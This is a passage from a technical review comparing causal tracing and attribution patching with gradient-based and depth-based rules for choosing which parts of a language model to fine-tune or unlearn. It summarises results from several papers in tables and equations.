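To test their selection of heads, Yin and colleagues also trained offsets on random heads and on heads chosen with the probes used in inference-time intervention. The table shows their results averaged over Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. MQuAKE tests whether a model can draw conclusions from a fact changed in the prompt, and CLUTRR tests reasoning about family relationships.

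| Task | Random heads (%) | Heads chosen by probes (%) | Heads chosen by LoFiT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 52.0 | 56.8 | 58.4 |
| MQuAKE | 68.1 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| CLUTRR | 88.2 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| Average | 69.4 | 71.9 | 73.4 |

The choice of heads clearly made some difference, but how much depended on the task. On CLUTRR, random heads did nearly as well as LoFiT's and better than those chosen by probes. On TruthfulQA, much of the advantage of probe-chosen heads over random ones comes from Llama-2-7B, where it was 10.5 points. In the other two models, it was 1.5 and 2.2 points.

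Differences in design could explain most of the conflict between Yin and colleagues' results and Wang and Veitch's. One is that Yin and colleagues scored TruthfulQA by multiple choice. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, located heads kept a small advantage on that measure, but random heads caught up on written answers.

The interventions also differ in flexibility. A LoFiT offset is the same at every token and for every prompt, but the strength of Wang and Veitch's edit changes with the activations in the layer. The choice of heads plausibly matters less as the intervention becomes more flexible. This fits the results, in which located heads had a large advantage with fixed, untrained vectors, a moderate one with trained offsets, and almost none with edits that adapt to the input. But flexibility can't be the only factor. Chen and colleagues trained all of the heads' weights, where the choice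 should matter even less, and still found that random heads helped less than located ones.

LoFiT does not use causal tracing to select heads either. It chooses heads whose adjustment reduced the loss on the task, which is a small test of what training them would achieve. LoFiT is therefore good evidence that location can matter, but it supports the sceptics' claim that a useful score has to measure the effect of training. Probe-chosen heads beat random ones on two of the three tasks, which is better evidence for localisation in the ordinary sense.

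### Whether tracing finds the wrong mechanism

Supporters of localisation can reply that the negative results come from locating the wrong thing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) makes this case with experiments on removing and changing facts. It argues that a model recalls a fact in stages. When the model processes an athlete's name, MLPs in early layers look up facts about that person, such as the sport they play, and add them to the residual stream. Later heads and MLPs extract the sport and turn it into an answer.

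Causal tracing and attribution patching measure effects on the final output, so Guo and colleagues expect them to favour the extraction stage, where a few components have large, direct effects, over the lookup stage, which is more spread out. Training the extraction components would then teach the model not to state the fact in a particular format, but the fact would still enter the residual stream, where other components could use it. Training layer 2 in the toy example has the same weakness.

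They located the lookup stage in two ways. For a dataset of 1,567 athletes in three sports, they trained probes to predict the sport from the activations after each layer, and picked the layers where accuracy rose quickly, which were 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. CounterFact has too many answers for such probes, so they used path patching twice. They first found the components with the largest direct effect on the output, which they took to be the extraction stage. Then they looked for the MLPs with the largest effect through those components.

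The second procedure is still causal localisation, but with different receivers. The dispute is therefore about which effects to trace as well as whether tracing helps.

In one experiment, Guo and colleagues trained models to forget which athletes play basketball while keeping all other facts. The sets of weights chosen by lookup, by tracing and at random were the same size. The first and third columns of figures show how often the model still gave the answer it was trained to forget, so lower is better.

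| Components trained | Forgotten facts, original prompt (%) | Other facts kept (%) | Forgotten facts, multiple choice (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

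Training the components found by attribution patching seemed to remove the facts completely, but the model still gave the forgotten answer to 77% of multiple-choice questions. Causal tracing did worse on both measures. Training the lookup MLPs removed the facts in both formats.

The comparison with training the whole model is much closer. Training the whole model left multiple-choice accuracy at 19.6%, against 11.0% for training the lookup MLPs, and lowered its MMLU score by less than two points. Guessing among the four sports would give 25%, so both models were avoiding the forgotten answer rather than guessing. The table is stronger evidence that tracing failed seriously than that locating the lookup MLPs brings a large benefit.

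Training the lookup MLPs had a larger advantage when Guo and colleagues changed the sports of 16 or 64 individual athletes. On multiple-choice questions, models trained this way gave the new sport more often than any other model, by more than 40%. But when the researchers assigned every athlete in one sport to golf, most choices of which components to train worked about equally well.

They also tested whether the old facts remained by retraining the edited models on the correct sports for half of the changed athletes. This brought back as much as 63% of the facts about the other half after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. Probes could also still read the old sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited using tracing. But models with random components or all weights trained also resisted relearning well, so here too, editing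 the lookup MLPs has a clearer advantage over tracing than over not localising at all.

For a set of 16 CounterFact facts, causal tracing selected 36% of the weights in the lookup MLPs and 30% of those in the extraction heads and MLPs, so it did find part of the lookup stage. Attribution patching selected 9% of the lookup weights and 60% of those in the extraction MLPs, so it better fits the explanation that tracing finds extraction instead of lookup.

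These experiments are compatible with *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which mostly measured whether an edit succeeds. On the original prompt, training almost any component succeeds here too, except random ones. The paraphrases in that study reworded the fact but still had the model complete a sentence. Guo and colleagues found the large differences when they switched to multiple choice, a format in which other components might retrieve the fact. A component's causal role may therefore do little to predict whether training there will work, but more to predict whether the change will survive a new kind of question.

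Using this method for other behaviours would take considerable work. Guo and colleagues could build on years of research into how models recall facts, and they identified the lookup stage by hand. If sycophancy also arises in stages, a developer would first have to work out which stage corresponds to lookup.

### Tracing as a guide to unlearning

In KUDA, Fang and colleagues do use causal tracing to choose which layers to train, and they compare their choice with others. KUDA lists the ten layers whose MLPs have the highest causal scores and orders them by depth. Starting near the middle of the list and moving deeper, it places a window of four neighbouring layers around each listed layer and selects the first window with at least three layers on the list. In Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, this selects layers 6 to 9. KUDA then trains only the last weight matrix of each MLP in those layers.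 The loss pushes the model's internal representation of the unwanted knowledge away from its original state, and KUDA removes the parts of each gradient that would most disturb the knowledge the model should keep.

KUDA lowered Zephyr's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 63.8% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its MMLU score only from 58.1% to 57.1%. RMU, an earlier method that also trains a few layers but chooses them by trial and error, gave practically the same results, 29.2% and 56.9%. KUDA did better on Qwen3-8B, which scored 28.4% on biology and 68.9% on MMLU after KUDA, against 36.5% and 60.0% after RMU. But the two methods also have different losses, and only KUDA filters its gradients, so the choice of layers may have had little to do with KUDA's better results on Qwen3-8B.

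The comparison between layers is more useful because it keeps the rest of the method fixed, and it only partly supports tracing. Training layers 12 to 15 or 21 to 24 did not remove the knowledge effectively, while any window within layers 4 to 9, which all have high MLP scores, worked about equally well. But training layers 3 to 6, where the scores peak, failed to remove the knowledge and severely damaged the model's other abilities. Training layers 10 to 12, which can also score highly, caused severe damage as well.

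A developer who trained the highest-scoring layers would therefore have done badly. Fang and colleagues suggest that the earliest of these layers handle general features of text, which many tasks share, and that the deepest handle the transition to attention-based processing. KUDA avoids both by starting in the middle of its list. However, Fang and colleagues designed this rule after seeing that layer position mattered, so its success in Zephyr is not an independent test of the scores.

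The type of component mattered too. When Fang and colleagues also trained the attention value matrices in the selected layers, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B forgot slightly more, but their MMLU scores fell by another 9 and 23 points respectively. This is consistent with KUDA's premise that unlearning should leave attention alone because it supports general abilities, though training more weights could also have contributed to the drop.

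KUDA traces each model only once, with the same 1,000 facts that Meng and colleagues used, and reuses the result for every unlearning task. Fang and colleagues justify this by showing that the MLP scores have nearly the same profile for general facts, BBC news and questions about Harry Potter. Reusing the result saves two to three hours of computation per task, but the similar profiles mean that the scores hardly depend on what the developer wants the model to forget. The scores may help the developer choose a depth at which to train, a choice that helped in GPT-J, but they can't be used to find where the model keeps one particular body of knowledge.

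## The case for choosing layers without causal tracing

Some researchers use evidence from training, instead of causal tracing, to find out what training a layer would achieve. They measure gradients, do a first training run to learn which changes mattered, or use a depth that has worked before. Like supporters of causal scoring, they think training every layer equally is wasteful, but they see no need to locate a mechanism first.

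### Surgical fine-tuning

Much of this work follows *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a study of image classifiers, not language models. The classifiers had been trained on one set of images and had to adapt to a small set that differed in some way. The usual practice was to train the last few layers. Lee and colleagues instead trained one block of layers at a time and found that the best block depended on how the new images differed. The first block was best for blurred or noisy images, a middle block for new subtypes of familiar classes (such as different vegetables), and the last layer for changes in how images related to labels.

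A network with two layers, $f(x) = v^\top \phi(Bx)$, shows why the best layer to train depends on how the data has changed. If every input is multiplied by an invertible matrix $A$, replacing $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ undoes the change exactly. If every label is multiplied by $t$, replacing $v$ with $tv$ is enough. Training the wrong layer may not work at all. Suppose $\phi$ turns negative numbers into zero, all the entries of $v$ are positive, and $t = -1$. The network then needs negative outputs, which no choice of $B$ can produce.

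Lee and colleagues also tested a case in which they knew where the fault was. They added noise to the weights of one part of a classifier, then trained one part at a time. The table shows the accuracy they recovered.

| Part trained | Noise in block 1 (%) | Noise in block 2 (%) | Noise in block 3 (%) | Noise in last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Block 2 | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
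| Block 3 | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| Everything | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

These results are rather good evidence for localisation. In three of the four cases, training the damaged block worked far better than training another block. When the damage was in block 1, it also worked clearly better than training everything. In the fourth case, the damage was in the last layer, and training block 3 repaired it just as well. But a developer can't assume that sycophancy has a single best place to repair, because it isn't damage to one block of a working model.

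Testing every block requires a separate training run for each, so Lee and colleagues looked for a signal that needs only one run. Their best rule, Auto-RGN, computes a relative gradient norm for each weight matrix or bias vector $i$:

$$\text{RGN}_i = \frac{\|g_i\|}{\|\theta_i\|}$$

At each epoch (one pass through the training data), Auto-RGN rescales these values to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies the learning rates by them. Nobody seems to have set continuous multipliers like these from causal scores in a language model. In the noise experiment, Auto-RGN gave the damaged part the highest rates without any tracing, and it reached 92.0% to 92.8% in all four cases. Its results on real changes in the data were more modest.

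| Dataset | What changed | All layers (%) | Best block (%) | Auto-RGN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | Image quality | 79.9 | 82.8 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-C | Image quality | 50.7 | 51.6 | 51.2 |
| Living-17 | Subtypes | 92.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | Subtypes | 79.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-Flip | Labels | 85.9 | 93.8 | 87.7 |
| Waterbirds | Link between background and label | 88.0 | 89.9 | 88.0 |
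| CelebA | Link between gender and hair colour | 82.2 | 86.2 | 82.2 |

Auto-RGN never did worse than training all layers, but it usually fell short of the best block, which Lee and colleagues found by validation. A second rule, which froze layers with noisy gradients, scored only 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip, so choosing layers by a plausible training signal can fail badly. The advantage of training the first block on corrupted images also shrank with more new data, so it may matter less to a developer with many thousands of examples.

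### Gradient norms in language models

Tian, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *GRASS*, use gradients to decide which layers of a language model to train at each stage. For each layer $l$ with $N_l$ weights, they average the size of the gradient over $T$ steps, then turn the averages into probabilities:

$$\bar g_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\frac{\|g_{l,t}\|^2}{N_l}}, \qquad p_l = \frac{\exp(\bar g_l/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\bar g_j/\tau)}$$

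The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the method favours layers with large gradients. If one layer's average exceeds another's by $\tau$, the method is about 2.7 times as likely to pick it. Training proceeds as follows:

1. For the first 150 steps, compute gradients without changing any weights.
2. Draw two layers at random with the probabilities $p_l$ and train only those.
3. After 25 steps, update the averages for the layers that trained, and draw again.

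The reasoning uses the same first-order approximation as attribution patching, applied to weights instead of activations. A small change $\Delta\theta_l$ alters the loss by about $g_l^\top \Delta\theta_l$, so a step of plain gradient descent on layer $l$ lowers the loss by about $\eta\|g_l\|^2$. If Adam moves each weight by about $\eta$ against its gradient, the loss falls by about $\eta$ times the sum of the gradients' absolute values. With either optimizer, training a layer with larger gradients lowers the loss faster, at least for one step.

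A weight can have large gradients and still change little over many steps. If its gradient is 1 on one batch and −1 on the next, the average size is 1, but training leaves the weight roughly where it started. Tian and colleagues average the sizes of separate gradients, so their measure can't distinguish this weight from one that training moves steadily in one direction.

GRASS was compared with full fine-tuning, rank-256 LoRA and LISA, an earlier method that picks layers to train at random, each with equal probability. Each figure is an average over either six arithmetic tests or eight commonsense tests.

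| Model | Task | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) | LISA (%) | GRASS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | Arithmetic | 33.5 | 32.0 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Gemma-2B | Arithmetic | 60.2 | 59.2 | 56.5 | 60.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Arithmetic | 60.5 | 59.1 | 56.6 | 59.6 |
| TinyLlama | Commonsense | 39.3 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 38.6 |
| Gemma-2B | Commonsense | 69.5 | 66.3 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Commonsense | 77.8 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 76.3 |

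GRASS beat LISA, which is close to a random control, every time, but the methods differed in more than how they chose layers. LISA drew new layers every 10 steps and GRASS every 25, and their learning rates were different. When Tian and colleagues made GRASS draw every 10 steps too, its average arithmetic score on Llama-2-7B fell from 59.6% to 57.1%, half a point above LISA. Much of GRASS's three-point lead on that model may therefore have little to do with using gradients to choose layers.

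Updating the probabilities during training seems to matter more. In a variant of GRASS that kept the probabilities from the first 150 steps, arithmetic accuracy on Llama-2-7B fell to 56.6%, the same as LISA's. On TinyLlama it fell to 30.7%, below LISA's, though on Gemma-2B the variant still beat LISA by 2.5 points. More than half of the drop on Llama-2-7B came from a single test, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, most causal scores are rankings made before training starts, and such rankings may go out of date quickly.

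The main practical advantage of GRASS is that it uses less memory. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B took 19.1 GB with GRASS and 51.3 GB with full fine-tuning. Training eight layers at a time instead of two raised its average arithmetic score to 62.3%, above full fine-tuning, so even with GRASS, a developer with memory to spare would do better to train more layers.

Gradients can also set the size of each adapter. IGU-LoRA, for example, uses integrated gradients to allocate LoRA rank.

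### Learning which changes mattered

Gradients predict the effect of a small step, but a developer can also train the model first and then check which changes were useful. Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, do this with a method called ILA. They fine-tune a model with LoRA until the loss settles, then hold the weights fixed and learn how much of each change to keep:

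$$\theta_i = \theta_i^{(0)} + \sigma(s_i)\,\Delta\theta_i$$

Here $\Delta\theta_i$ is the change that training made to weight matrix $i$, and $\sigma$ maps the score $s_i$ to a number between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts the scores to minimise the loss. Shi and colleagues use "layer" to mean a single weight matrix, and Llama-2-7B has 225 of these.

The scores are closer to causal tracing than they may look. By the chain rule, the gradient for each score is

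$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i} = \sigma(s_i)\big(1-\sigma(s_i)\big)\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{\!\top} \Delta\theta_i$$

The last two factors have the same form as attribution patching, a gradient multiplied by a difference, but the difference is between a matrix's weights before and after training rather than its activations on two prompts. ILA therefore estimates the effect of changing the weights, which is the intervention a developer cares about. However, it needs a training run before it can be used to choose which matrices to train. After 1% of training, the Jaccard similarity between the matrices it selected and its final selection was only 0.69. After 25%, it was 0.91.

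Shi and colleagues selected the top 75% of matrices for each of three instruction datasets. The selections had a similarity of about 0.9, well above the 0.6 or so expected from two random selections of that size. About 84% of the matrices in one dataset's bottom quarter were also in another's. Shi and colleagues conclude that one search per model is enough. Searching once saves computation, but the similarity also suggests that the ranking mostly reflects the model and what instruction datasets have in common, not the details of a particular task.

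They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B again on one of these datasets, freezing the quarter of the matrices with the lowest learned scores. The model scored 45.8% on MMLU, compared with 44.6% with ordinary LoRA. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen matrices gave 44.2% and 44.0% in two attempts, while freezing the first ones gave 44.0% and the last ones 44.6%. These comparisons are a useful control, and they favour the learned scores.

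The evidence that ILA improves conversation is weaker. In the control comparison, ILA scored 4.15 on MT-Bench, where another language model grades the answers, and ordinary LoRA scored 3.98. Shi and colleagues' main comparison of the two methods appears to report the same experiment, because the MMLU results are identical, but the MT-Bench scores there are 4.33 and 4.02. ILA's score therefore differs by 0.18 between the two reports, slightly more than its 0.17 lead over LoRA in the control comparison.

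### Fixed bands of layers

The cheapest option is to choose layers by depth, without measuring anything in the model at hand. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, propose Mid-Block Efficient Tuning, which puts LoRA adapters only in a middle band:

$$m_l = \begin{cases} 1 & 0.2L < l \le 0.8L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They compared official base models with their fine-tuned versions and found that internal representations had changed most in the last layers. In their own fine-tuning runs, the weights of the last layers also changed most. They suspect that training overwrites older knowledge there, while the middle layers can absorb new information with less damage.

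To test this, they divided OLMo2 models of four sizes into five equal segments and trained adapters in some segments, keeping the number of trainable weights nearly constant. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-weight model reached 37.5% with adapters in the second segment from the input, compared with 28% with adapters in all five. The 13-billion model did best with adapters in the second to fourth segments (30%, compared with 27% for all five), and the 32-billion model with adapters in the second and third (32%, compared with 29%). Training adapters in only the first or last segment usually did worse than training them in all five.

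The best band was always somewhere in the middle, but its exact position varied, so a developer following a fixed rule would still have to search for it. The accuracies are also odd, because the 32-billion-parameter model should be much better at mathematics than the 7-billion one, yet with adapters everywhere the two differed by only one point. The fine-tuning or the scoring may have limited all three models, and if so, the choice of band could matter less in a better set-up. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between base and fine-tuned models. This intervenes on the weights directly, but in the example they report for MMLU, scores changed by 0.3 percentage points or less.

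The results are evidence against choosing layers by how much training changes them. The last layers changed most but were among the worst to train.

In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Zhang and Dong (2025) favoured training the last layers. They divided the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen1.5-7B into thirds, expecting the first third to handle grammar, the middle third logic, and the last third facts and reasoning. They trained each third separately with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then judged about 500 pairs of answers per base model for each comparison. The table gives net win rates (the share of pairs won minus the share lost), pooled across the two base models.

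| Comparison | Grammar | Coherence | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third against all layers | +0.52 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Middle third against all layers | +0.53 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Last third against all layers | +0.63 | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| All layers against original model | +0.62 | −0.12 | +0.03 |

Training the last third of the layers gave the best results on every measure. If each third handled a different skill, training the first third should have helped grammar most, and training the middle third should have helped coherence most. Zhang and Dong take the result as support for targeted training, but it looks more like evidence that one depth suits DPO generally. The coherence advantage was statistically clear only in Qwen.

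The grammar column is another reason for caution. In all four comparisons, the model named first won by 0.52 to 0.63, whether it was a partly trained model compared with a fully trained one or a fully trained model compared with the original. A judge that favours whichever answer it sees first could produce the same pattern. Comparing the partly trained models directly with the original would help settle this, but Zhang and Dong do not report that comparison.

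These two depth rules recommend different layers, and L2-LoRA's rule of protecting the first third of the model agrees more with the second rule. The methods used different tasks and training losses, so each rule may be right for its own setting. But a developer with a new task has no obvious way to know which rule applies.

### Learning rates inside an adapter

Unlike the language-model methods described so far, *One Rate Is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives different learning rates to the parts it trains. It varies the rates within each LoRA adapter instead of across layers. An adapter of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ pieces, each a column of the matrix $B$ times a row of the matrix $A$. In Llama-2-7B, the fastest piece of a typical adapter changed twice as fast as the slowest, and in the most uneven 1% of adapters it changed more than eight times as fast. The pieces that changed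 slowly early in training stayed slow, which left some of the adapter's rank almost unused.

Their method, AnLR-LoRA, gives each piece $k$ a multiplier $s_k$:

$$\log s_k = \alpha \log\frac{1}{\tilde\nu_k} + \beta \log \tilde c_k$$

Here $\tilde\nu_k$ is how fast the piece is changing and $\tilde c_k$ is how consistently its gradients point the same way, both relative to the adapter's average. The method speeds up slow pieces with consistent gradients and slows down fast pieces with noisy ones. It also limits extreme values and rescales the multipliers to average one in each adapter. For example, if an adapter has two pieces with speeds of 0.5 and 1.5 and consistencies of 1.2 and 0.8, the multipliers are 1.64 and 0.36 with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and no limits. Wang and colleagues apply the multipliers to the finished Adam update, so Adam can't cancel them.

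Wang and colleagues report that AnLR-LoRA consistently did better than ordinary LoRA on commonsense reasoning, text generation and following instructions about images. The gains held over a wide range of base learning rates, so a poorly chosen rate for ordinary LoRA is unlikely to explain them.

These gains are not evidence about which layers to train, because the multipliers average one in every adapter and so leave each layer's average learning rate unchanged. AnLR-LoRA also slows down whatever is already changing fast, whereas GRASS and Auto-RGN favour parts with large gradients. The two policies can be combined by favouring layers with large gradients and slowing the fastest-changing parts within each layer, but a large gradient is evidently not always a reason to train something faster.

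### What a causal score might still add

None of these papers appears to compare its signal with a causal score. Tian and colleagues say that their gradient norm is not "a complete or causal measure" of importance, and Zhang and Dong suggest that causal mediation analysis might find better blocks than their equal thirds. AG-REPA comes closest to a direct comparison. In an audio model, the layers with the highest causal scores did slightly better than those with the largest gradients. Because gradient and causal rankings can differ, computation is not the only consideration in choosing between them.

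Saving computation is not a strong reason to avoid causal tracing when choosing whole layers. Adaptive-LoRA scores every layer of a small model in about a minute, while GRASS adds about 2% to the training time of Llama-2-7B and ILA needs at least a quarter of a training run. For heads and neurons, gradient-based methods still need less computation than causal tracing. Choosing layers by depth requires no computation beyond the experiments needed to choose the band of layers.

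Supporters of causal scoring can answer that a gradient shows where the loss falls fastest but doesn't identify the mechanism being changed. In the earlier toy example, layer 1 produced the whole tendency to apologise from a signal of 1, while layer 2 read a signal of 5 but contributed nothing. The gradients for their weights are therefore 1 and 5, and learning rates proportional to them, with a mean of one, are 0.33 and 1.67. If each weight moves at its learning rate, the behaviour is removed in about 31% fewer steps than at uniform rates, mostly by training layer 2 to cancel layer 1.

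When the user rewords the objection and layer 2's signal drops to 2, the metric, originally 2, returns to 1.15 after training with the gradient rule and to 1.0 after uniform training, but stays at zero after training layer 1 alone. The gradient rule was the fastest method and the least robust. The experiments above would mostly miss this kind of failure because they test accuracy or general quality, not whether a specific behaviour stays away when the wording changes.

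However, the example also contains a reply for those who would do without tracing. Suppose the training data include both wordings. With $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the two weights, removing the behaviour then requires

$$w_1 + 5w_2 = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_1 + 2w_2 = 0$$

The only solution is $w_1 = w_2 = 0$. Layer 2 can no longer cancel the behaviour for both wordings at once, so training has to remove it from layer 1, even if every layer trains at the same rate. More varied examples can therefore replace a causal map if the developer thinks of the right variations. Knowing which layer produces a behaviour would be more useful when nobody can list the ways it might return.

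## Whether the causal map is accurate and survives training

A causal map can help in that situation only if it correctly identifies the components that produce the behaviour and stays correct as training changes the model. There are problems with both conditions. The scores depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt, how well a gradient estimate matches a real patch, and how the rest of the model reacts when one part stops working. They also describe the model before training, so they may not hold afterwards.

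### How the prompt is corrupted

Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the subject's vectors. The main alternative is to swap the key word for another of the same kind, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They corrupted only the second "John", restored one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With the probability of the right name as the metric, each method detected six of the 13 heads in the main classes of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, but at most four of the six were the same. Each method therefore missed some of the circuit's heads, but neither detected any heads outside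 it.

The methods disagree because noise damages more than the information it is meant to hide. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" gives another ordinary sentence, whose right answer is "John". The heads that copy a name into the output still work, but they attend to the other name. In intact sentences, these heads give the right name an average attention of 0.58. After noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring earlier components helps less after noise because the heads that read their output no longer work normally. For example, restoring the group of earlier heads that carries the signal about which name to avoid recovered the whole logit difference after a replacement but only 49% of it after noise. Noise also made head 0.10, which normally helps, look harmful, probably because this head reads the noised vector directly.

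The corruption method also changes the layer profile. When Zhang and Nanda traced facts in GPT-2 XL, the MLP peak around layer 16 hardly stood out with replacement and was two to five times as high with noise. Multipliers proportional to the scores would therefore favour the middle layers much more if the developer used noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacement gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever a suitable word exists, because the model has seen similar sentences in training but has never seen the noise.

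The choice of which word to corrupt also matters. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the three heads that copy names, while corrupting the first two names found all of them with almost every technique. Patching can trace only the information that the corruption removed. The choice of metric can also hide components. After the replacement, the model gave the original correct name a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Head 11.10, which pushes strongly against the correct name, scored only −0.022 and went undetected, but the logit difference revealed it. A developer who wants to strengthen heads that oppose a behaviour therefore needs a metric that can detect them.

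### When gradient estimates fail

Attribution patching adds errors of its own, because it assumes that the metric changes in a straight line between the two activations. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, take the Taylor expansion one term further. With $\delta$ for the change in the activation and $H$ for the matrix of the metric's second derivatives, the error is

$$\underbrace{F(a+\delta) - F(a)}_{\text{real patch}} - \underbrace{\delta^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}}_{\text{estimate}} = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{higher-order terms}$$

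The first term on the right is usually the largest part of the error, and it comes mainly from how later layers respond to the patch. Earlier corrections used the curvature of the patched component (the local curvature), which is easier to compute. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (correlation 0.04). Correcting with the local curvature produced errors of more than 750%.

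Their own correction adds $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ to the estimate. This doesn't require the full matrix $H$, because differentiating the product of gradient and $\delta$ a second time gives $H\delta$ directly. The same term gives a reliability score,

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\text{estimate}|}$$

In the earlier example, where the estimate was −0.7, if $\delta^\top H\delta$ were 0.4, the corrected estimate would be −0.5 and $\tilde R$ would be 0.29. An $\tilde R$ near 1 means the error could be as large as the estimate. For large changes, the correction can overshoot, so a multi-step version divides the path into equal steps and corrects each one.

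The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. In the greater-than task, the model has to complete a year so that it is later than one already mentioned.

| Model | Task | Attribution patching (%) | One-step correction (%) | Five-step correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
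| Llama-3.1-8B | Names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M | Names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Greater-than | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The five-step correction removes most of the error on names in two of the three models, but very little on facts. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction doubled the error. The facts may be an unusually hard case, because Zhang and Wang corrupted those prompts by replacing the token in a fixed position with a random one, which can change the activations a lot. Saturation also remains a problem. In the earlier example of a metric that is flat above 1, the slope and curvature are both zero at the clean value of 3, so the one-step correction changes nothing. The five-step correction gives an estimate of −0.6, but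 the true effect is −1.

Errors of this size can change which heads a developer trains. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 ranks 7th by its real effect on names but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction raises the head to 12th. Without it, a developer training only the top 20 heads would freeze head 4.11.

The reason to correct an estimate instead of running the real patch is less clear. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for the one-step correction, while a real patch takes one forward pass, which is less computation, and is exact. The reliability score needs the same second-order term, so flagging a doubtful head takes about as much computation as correcting it. Their results are more useful as a warning about errors in the estimates, and support Syed and colleagues' advice to narrow down the candidates with gradients and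 then patch those that remain.

### Components that compensate for one another

Real patches and ablations have a different weakness. They can make a component look less important than it is, because other components can compensate when it is disabled, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. This is called self-repair, and *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways it happens.

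Some later heads and neurons normally suppress the signal of earlier ones, and they suppress less when that signal is missing.

Normalisation also offsets part of the lost signal. Before a component reads the residual stream, the model rescales the stream to a standard size. Suppose three heads each add 1 in the direction of "Apologies" and other components add 4 in a perpendicular direction. The stream has length 5, and the share pointing towards "Apologies" is 3/5, or 0.60. Without one of the heads, the length falls to 4.47 and the share to 0.45. The developer has removed a third of the signal, but the signal that later components read has fallen by only a quarter.

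Edin and colleagues' own discovery concerns attention. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so taking attention away from one word gives it to others. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two words that carry the same information. If the researcher blocks one, the head attends fully to the other, and its output does not change. Only blocking both has an effect. The gradient misses this too. Write $s_j$ for the attention weight on word $j$, and $c_j$ for how much the metric gains from each unit of attention to that word. The slope of the metric with respect to the raw attention score $a_j$ is

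$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j} = s_j\Big(c_j - \sum_k s_k c_k\Big)$$

If two words each have an attention weight of 0.5 and equal values of $c$, the bracket is zero for both, so every component that helped direct the head's attention to them will score too low. This could easily happen with sycophancy, because several words in "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" express the same doubt.

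GIM changes the backward pass to counteract self-repair. It flattens the attention weights when computing gradients, treats the normalisation factor as a constant, and divides gradients where the model multiplies two quantities. In tests on seven models, its rankings predicted the effect of removing many features together better than other gradient methods did. Yet Zhang and Wang found that it matched the results of single-head patches less closely than plain attribution patching did in 12 of 13 comparisons. These findings are compatible because single-head patches include the self-repair that GIM is meant to undo.

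A low score caused by self-repair is correct in the sense that changing that component alone would achieve little. But it is misleading if a developer relies on it to freeze the component and train others, because the frozen component can then sustain the behaviour.

### Gradient and causal rankings

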